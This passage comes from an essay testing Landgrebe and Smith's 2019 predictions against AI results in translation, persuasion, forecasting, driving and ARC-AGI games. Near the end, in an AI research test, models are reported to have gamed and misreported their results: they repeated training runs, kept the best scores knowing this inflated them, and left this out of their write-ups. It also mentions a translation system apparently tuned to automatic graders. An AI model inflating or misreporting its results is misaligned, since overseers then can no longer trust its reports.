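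The human baseline could have been stronger, since these translations aren't necessarily checked as thoroughly as a published novel or a sworn legal translation. A researcher with translation experience also reviewed part of the Serbian results and found that the annotators had missed some words that don't exist and marked some correct passages as errors. When the researcher rescored 40 documents, Gemini still clearly beat the human translation, which was about level with two other systems.

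Programs that grade translations are less trustworthy than human annotators. The programs ranked a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but people ranked it considerably lower. Kocmi and colleagues suspect this happened because its developers trained it with rewards from similar grading programs. Translation has no automatic checker as reliable as the rules of Go, so a system can learn to raise its score without translating better.

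The 2026 round is less useful for comparing machines with people because, according to WMT (2026), its reference translations are machine output edited by people or selected by programs. *In the Blind* (2026) describes how one such set went through the human evaluation as if it were another competing system.

Machine translation is worse for languages with little text to learn from. The best system scored 9.8 for Maasai, and the systems often wrote Swahili when asked for Maasai. The human translation scored only 9.6, so something may have been wrong with the test as well. *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) covers 100 medical documents in Tetun, a language of East Timor. Its human translations were rated higher than a language model's for accuracy and fluency, although both were rated highly. These results support Landgrebe and Smith's condition that data must be abundant. The systems that wrote Swahili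 also failed without warning, as Landgrebe and Smith said models would.

### Novels and two nurses

A published literary translation is a more demanding baseline. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate the first 30 or so pages of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels into English. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to draft, review and revise. Fifteen keen readers compared the results with the published translations, without knowing which was which.

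The readers preferred the human version in 522 of 772 cases (68%) when they compared short passages side by side. After reading whole excerpts, they preferred it in 19 of 30 cases, which could be chance. They identified the AI version in only 17 of 30 cases and tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human. The AI's quality also varied more within a single book.

The AI subscriptions for the whole experiment cost $400. Even if all of that was spent on the 15 excerpts, which total about 115,000 words, the cost was about a third of a cent per word. At a hypothetical rate of 12 cents a word, a human translator would charge about $13,800. So machine translation of novels is more efficient in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, though the quality is somewhat lower. Their first type of success does occur in language, at least if nobody has to spend weeks correcting the translation.

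Some of the remaining mistakes are simple. Zouhar and colleagues asked several systems to translate "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech, which has different words for male and female nurses. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the female word, even though the record is a men's record. The sentence is one of 3,456 inputs in 109 languages that contributors submitted because leading systems got them wrong, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. But translating it correctly requires the kind of inference from world knowledge that Landgrebe and Smith said networks couldn't make.

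### The cat and the mouse

Their own example was a pair of sentences:

- The cat caught the mouse because it was slow.
- The cat caught the mouse because it was quick.

"It" is the mouse in the first sentence and the cat in the second. Readers can't tell this from the grammar, so they have to know something about chasing. Landgrebe and Smith doubted whether engineers could give a network this knowledge.

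Researchers had been collecting such pairs since 2012 under the name Winograd Schema Challenge. By 2019 the best programs got more than 90% of the original puzzles right, so other researchers built WinoGrande, a harder set of about 44,000. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), people scored 94% on WinoGrande and the best model at the time scored 79.1%. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023 but still made about twice as many mistakes as people, though the comparison is rough because researchers usually test models on a different part of the set. Much stronger models have come out since. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) notes that the puzzles were easier for language models than researchers had expected.

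A model could score well without reasoning about chasing if it has learned to associate "quick" with cats and "slow" with whatever gets caught. The paired sentences make this shortcut harder to use, but not every WinoGrande puzzle is paired.

Language models that solve Winograd puzzles can also be worse than specialised programs at ordinary pronouns. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) compared language models of up to 70 billion parameters with programs trained specifically to link pronouns to nouns. The specialised programs did relatively badly on the puzzles but beat the language models on certain pronouns in text not written as a test. The largest commercial models may do better than those tested. Still, Landgrebe and Smith chose an example that language models now handle well, and a newspaper article might have been a harder test.

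### Where the missing context came from

Engineers trained the models to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous collections of text, and didn't program in any rules about cats. If the model assigns probability p to the actual next word, its loss is −ln p, and gradient descent reduces the average loss.

Suppose a story includes "The cat caught the mouse because it was slow. A faster mouse would have escaped." When the model reaches "A faster", it has to predict "mouse". If it gives "mouse" a probability of 20%, the loss is 1.61; at 80%, it is 0.22. A model that has linked "it" to the mouse will predict this word better than one that has linked it to the cat. Nobody labelled the pronoun, but over billions of sentences the model lowers its loss by picking up whatever regularities in the earlier text help predict the next word.

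Next-word training avoids several of Landgrebe and Smith's objections. They assumed that language systems would need annotated examples, which are expensive because experts have to write them, but in this training any text supplies both the inputs and the answers. The model also reads thousands of words before the one it is predicting, so sentences no longer come without context. Landgrebe and Smith accepted that a network could learn about a cause if its training text described it, but they thought someone would have to build a special collection for each subject. Ordinary text already contains many statements that smoking causes lung cancer, for example.

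Reading about known causes is different from discovering new ones. If a model found an unfamiliar link in hospital records between a drug and patient deaths, it would still need an experiment, or a very careful analysis, to find out whether the drug caused the deaths.

Landgrebe and Smith's complaint about the amount of data is also still valid. They wanted practical systems to learn from thousands to millions of examples, and language models need vastly more text than that. But developers do this training only once per model. Afterwards, a user can often describe a new task in a sentence or two, because the model already has much of the background knowledge.

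### Persuading strangers

Most uses of language have no single correct answer to score against, so researchers measure how the words affect people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had British participants rate their agreement with a political claim, discuss it in writing with a person or an AI without being told which, and rate it again. The table gives the change in agreement, in percentage points, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

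| Human persuaders | Number | Change they produced | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

This is one of the strongest human baselines in any study of language models. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No individual debater reliably outperformed the AI.

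The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied almost exactly with the coached debaters. Its lead seems to have come from how much it could write, though an AI that matches coached champions at their own pace is still a very good persuader. In Capture the Flag, by contrast, delayed agents still beat strong players, which suggested better teamwork.

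The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 when the AI had to slow down, and conditions with more claims were more persuasive. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well, and participants mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The AI was better than the debaters at changing minds, but the study doesn't settle whether it left people better informed, since some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others much less so.

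The AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the change in opinion did not last. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. When participants had a second chance to donate after about four and a half months, the study found no lasting effect from either the AI or the humans. The study also covered only written conversations between strangers. Canvassers normally work face to face, and in the study they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

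### Forecasting the news

Landgrebe and Smith gave the oil price as their example of a hopeless prediction problem. Language models now do about as well as professionals in forecasting contests, which cover real events that are also hard to predict.

In summer 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on the forecasting site Metaculus (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

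Although the teams tied, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots, instead of the best ten, trailed the professionals by 12 points. If Metaculus picked the ten bots by their results in the same season, some of them probably got in through luck, and the tie would slightly overstate the bots' skill.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares current models with people who have outstanding forecasting records. Those people last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute estimates statistically how they would do now. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models keep improving while the human score stays fixed. The objection is fair, and the institute concedes that its estimate gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round with human forecasters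 for autumn 2026.

None of this makes the oil price predictable, and professionals and bots may be equally bad at the hardest questions. But Landgrebe and Smith were describing a model that learns directly from pairs of news and prices, whereas a language model can use general knowledge about wars and markets, as a human forecaster does.

### Three predictions from 2019

Landgrebe and Smith also named an application for each of their types they thought would soon be possible. For cheap repetitive work, it was highway driving in roughly average weather. For pattern-finding, it was scientific searches in fields such as biology and astronomy. For game-like tasks, it was maintenance robots, for instance to remove nuclear waste.

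Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, carried paying passengers in driverless cars on the streets of several American cities for years before it opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025. In a study published that year, the company's researchers compared its cars' crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with those of people driving on similar streets in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

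The human baseline was the average driver, including drunk and exhausted ones, so a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat. The company was also assessing its own cars, and the figures don't cover freeways, which Landgrebe and Smith's prediction was about. The figures are also of little use for comparing deaths. Americans have roughly one road death per 80 million miles, so human drivers would have been expected to cause fewer than one over the distance the company's cars drove.

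The record seems to conflict with another claim in the same paper. Landgrebe and Smith say that their objections "rule out entirely" using machine learning alone to drive cars or to run nuclear power stations and intensive care units. They consider such systems too easy to fool and too opaque for settling liability, and they attribute any success to luck. A large reduction in injuries over tens of millions of miles isn't luck in any useful sense. But their claim is about machine learning alone, and Waymo's cars also rely on laser and radar sensors, detailed maps and staff who can answer a car's queries remotely. The claim may be true of learned networks on their own and still be a poor guide to whether a driverless taxi is safe.

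The prediction about science came true most clearly. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from laboratory measurements to predict the shapes of proteins, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Progress on nuclear waste has been slower. In November 2024, people operating equipment by remote control took the first sample of melted fuel from the Fukushima plant, recovering less than a gram. A robot that learns such work by trial and error needs a realistic simulator, as the racing drone did, and that is hard to build when nobody knows exactly what the inside of a wrecked reactor looks like.

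### Is general AI impossible?

Landgrebe and Smith didn't aim at general AI in 2019. They proposed combining networks with formal logic for particular kinds of document. They later made a much broader argument in a book, which they revised after language models became popular. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, hold that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. In outline:

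1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system.
2. Mathematics cannot model such a system well enough for it to run on a computer.
3. Therefore no computer can equal human intelligence.

The publisher's description of the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* says the book's argument already applies to models such as ChatGPT. Smith says in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022) that overcoming the obstacle would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus.

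The book has serious readers outside philosophy. The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* looked for the best book-length technical argument against the idea that AI will soon doom the world, and chose this one.

The main objection is that the third step doesn't follow from the first two without a further premise, that a machine can match what people do only by modelling the system that does it. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a model of his brain, and the persuasion study measured changes of opinion regardless of how the AI produced its sentences. Claude also didn't have to reproduce a mathematician's neurons to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, in a proof that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026.

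The second step is also less clear than it looks, because it depends on what a model is for. Meteorologists cannot predict the weather on a particular day three months from now, but they can usually predict whether it will rain tomorrow. Similarly, mathematics may be good enough to build a machine that does a person's job, even if it never models a brain exactly.

Landgrebe and Smith can reply that Go, translation and persuasion are separate tasks, and that human intelligence is the ability to cope with situations nobody has prepared for. This is a better defence than their arguments about the score of 28.4 or the cat and the mouse. Language models can do a much wider range of tasks than the networks of 2019, but people chose the tasks in this section, and the models had been trained on an enormous amount of text about most of them. Tests such as ARC-AGI-3 are meant to remove that advantage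 by using games the system has never seen.

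## Tests on tasks the system has not seen

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued for testing systems on tasks they have not seen. He pointed out that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a task if they supply enough training data or build in enough knowledge. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go by playing millions of practice games, but we can't tell from that skill how quickly it could learn something else. Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

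### Skill and what it cost to learn

Chollet's formula averages over a range of tasks. For each task, a system gets credit for reaching a given level of skill, and more credit if its training left it more to work out for itself. The formula then divides the credit by everything the system started with or was shown. In a much simplified form:

efficiency = difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

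Suppose two systems learn a new card game equally well, and the difficulty is 10 for both. The first has prior knowledge of 2 and experience of 3, so its efficiency is 10/(2 + 3), or 2. The second has the same prior knowledge but needed experience of 98, so its efficiency is 10/(2 + 98), or 0.1. The first learned 20 times as efficiently, even though a tournament between them would be a draw.

The numbers are invented because nobody can measure these quantities exactly. Chollet defines them using algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. No general method can find that length. In practice, the formula is a guide to designing tests.

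*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of intelligence. That is enough to make the tests worth running.

### A puzzle with three examples

Chollet's paper introduced a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, but an invented puzzle with a single row shows the idea. R is a red square, B is a blue square and a dot is an empty square.

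| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R · · R | R R R R |
| Example 2 | · B · · · B | · B B B B B |
| Example 3 | R · · B | R · · B |
| Test | B · · B · R | ? |

The first example fits a rule of filling the whole row, but the second does not, because its first square stays empty. The third example shows that the two ends must match, so the answer is B B B B · R.

The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist and that a shape has an inside and an outside. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds to solve a typical puzzle from the first set and about 300 seconds for one from its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs an annual contest. The winning program in 2020 solved about 20% of the first set by brute-force search. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal,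 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a square or undo a move. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The first level is easy and teaches the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions are no advantage, unlike in Quake.

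The score depends on the number of actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a, then

level score = (h / a)²

Later levels count for more. In an invented game with five levels, an agent might do this:

| Level | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3 |
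| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 5 |

The weighted average is 5.5/15, or 37%, although the agent finished four of the five levels. An agent gets a little extra credit for beating the human baseline on a level, but its score for a game can't exceed 100%.

The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game for up to 30 minutes, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that some people solved each one, but a typical person would fail some of them. The human baseline for a level is the median among those who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck.

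The best general models scored close to zero at first. The GPT-6 Astra scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the last three rows come from Faisal.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 0.5% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
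| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

Zvi Mowshowitz had given Fable 5.2's score as 79% in November. On either figure, it leads on the standard setup.

Some of the early failure may have come from trouble with pictures and spatial reasoning rather than with learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, and on these versions people no longer needed fewer steps than models. The evidence is limited, since some of the games' logic was spatial and could not be reproduced exactly in text.

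### What the adapted setup changes

In the standard setup, a model's visible reply carries over to its next turn but its private reasoning does not, so the model has to include in its reply whatever it will need later. The adapted setup keeps the private reasoning between turns and condenses the older parts of a long session.

OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company says it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve long-standing mathematical problems and finish a Pokémon game but did badly on this benchmark. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), keeping the model's reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced a sixth as much output.

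Neither setting gives the model any information about the games. ARC Prize's results suggest that they mainly help it remember. With the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning level, including the one labelled "none". The people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the adapted setup is probably the fairer comparison with them. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies because they all get the same interface.

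The foundation hired researchers to use three of the public games to build supporting programs around models, then tested these programs on the other public games. On a variant of one game, a program from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the score was 0% with or without the program. The *ARC-AGI-3* report concludes that programs written for particular games mostly measure the intelligence of the people who designed them, and the benchmark's official leaderboard excludes them.

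With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games. Astra wrote notes on objects, rules and plans in its own compact shorthand.

The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempt and $5 more if they succeeded. Even for a game that only two in ten people could finish, that comes to about $69 per solution, excluding the cost of running the test centre. In Landgrebe and Smith's terms, the model was more effective than people but less efficient, although they expected machines to be both in games. Falling prices could soon make the model more efficient too.

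### Whether the games stay unfamiliar

A test of unfamiliar tasks loses some of its value once developers can practise for it. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not, with its first two sets of puzzles. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. As one sign of this, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 while solving a puzzle. ARC files use those numbers for the two colours, but the model's instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering.

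ARC-AGI-3 makes this harder. Only 25 games are public and 110 are kept back for testing. The hidden games are more difficult and mostly work differently from the public ones. Designers also had to show that each game was new. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as their separate solutions combined.

Developers can still prepare for a test's format. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built for the 2026 contest from a Chinese model with downloadable weights. The agent tests guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of actions and saves the confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code in files. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, running for nine hours on one graphics card without internet access. It did not train on the test games, but everything around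 the model was designed for games of this kind.

The published scores don't show how much practice on similar games improved the big companies' models. The scoring counts only the actions a system takes during the test, while Chollet's original formula would also count earlier practice as experience and give a lower result for the same performance. A score of 100% therefore shows only that a model can learn a new game of this type in no more steps than a person. A language model trained on an enormous amount of text is very unlikely to have reached that point with as little experience as a person, although people also have earlier experience that isn't subtracted from the human baseline.

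ARC Prize does not call GPT-6 Astra generally intelligent. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike much of life. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, found the model's use of symbolic descriptions impressive but asked how robust that ability was. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects more broadly that a test built around one kind of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

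### Performance and breadth on separate scales

One response is to rate performance and breadth separately instead of looking for a single number, as Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind did in *Levels of AGI*, first released in 2023. Except in the lowest row, their grid compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. The team decided where to place the examples, and the placements date from that time.

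| Level | Performance | Narrow tasks | Wide range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Smart speakers | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero | None |

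A Go program can reach the highest level of performance at its narrow task without becoming any more general. KataGo belongs at the same level as AlphaZero for ordinary games, though its losses to an amateur are hard to reconcile with "better than everyone".

Current language models are harder to place. In the contests described earlier, they matched professional forecasters, outperformed many professional translators, and helped to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. But a place in the right-hand column depends on performance across most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, and strong results on some tasks don't make up for weak ones on others. "Competent" seems a reasonable guess for the strongest models of late 2026, but nobody has compared them with skilled adults on a representative sample of tasks, and it isn't obvious what such a sample would contain.

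### From poker to mathematics

If a system learned something general from games, training on them should improve its performance elsewhere. Bo Liu and colleagues tested this in *SPIRAL* (2025). They trained a language model with four billion parameters by self-play on Kuhn poker, a version of poker with three cards and two players. Its results improved by 8.6% on mathematics tests and by 8.4% on tests of general reasoning, although the training contained no mathematics problems. The same model improved less when they trained it to imitate 25,000 expert games, so seeing games written out can't account for the whole effect.

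A model that had already learned to reason at length gained much less, about 2%. Game training may partly have taught the first model habits the second already had, such as working through cases before answering.

Another 2025 experiment makes the cause of the improvement harder to identify. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a mathematics model from the same Qwen family with random rewards. Its score on a mathematics test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards depended on correct answers. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Almost any reinforcement learning may bring out reasoning that a Qwen model had already learned from its training text, so better mathematics after poker training doesn't prove that the model learned anything from poker. A convincing experiment would also train a copy of the model for just as long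 with rewards unrelated to winning, and repeat the comparison on several model families.

Improvement within one game is easier to measure. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* describes a test in which models play the same board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to get substantially better with practice. The copies of KataGo and the Quake agents that people learned to beat could not improve this way. But getting better at one board game requires much less generalization than applying what was learned in poker to algebra.

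### Reinventing a training method

Research is a harder test of handling unfamiliar problems, because the answer may not be in anything the model has read. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the results of an October 2026 test by Epoch AI of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper describing it. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, no internet access and a strong existing method to improve on.

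Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. After Epoch AI accounted for the slowdown and excluded changes that broke the task's rules, the figure was 15%. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than an average run. The models' reasoning shows they knew this would inflate their scores. Sol's write-up left out the repeated runs and Fable 5's mentioned them only briefly, so a person had to check everything.

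The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score among the models by rebuilding part of the human method, without citing a source for the idea. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several experiments went badly. Neither matched the original, which suggests that it was difficult to carry out a known idea as well as to think of a new one.

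The human baseline in this test is demanding because Epoch AI chose a paper that had succeeded, and most research ideas fail. A fairer comparison would give a group of researchers the same starting point and computing time without letting them see the answer. Some of them would probably achieve nothing either. The test also covers only one training method, which is a very small sample.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reached a similar result with a different design. Agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded their work. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Authors may judge approaches that differ from their own too harshly, but the results of Epoch AI's test, which used measured scores, were also disappointing.

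A wrong guess in an ARC game wastes a few actions, and the player can usually see the mistake on the screen straight away. Testing a wrong guess about a training method can take hours of computing, and the result may be too noisy to interpret. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require finding new ideas instead of applying known ones.
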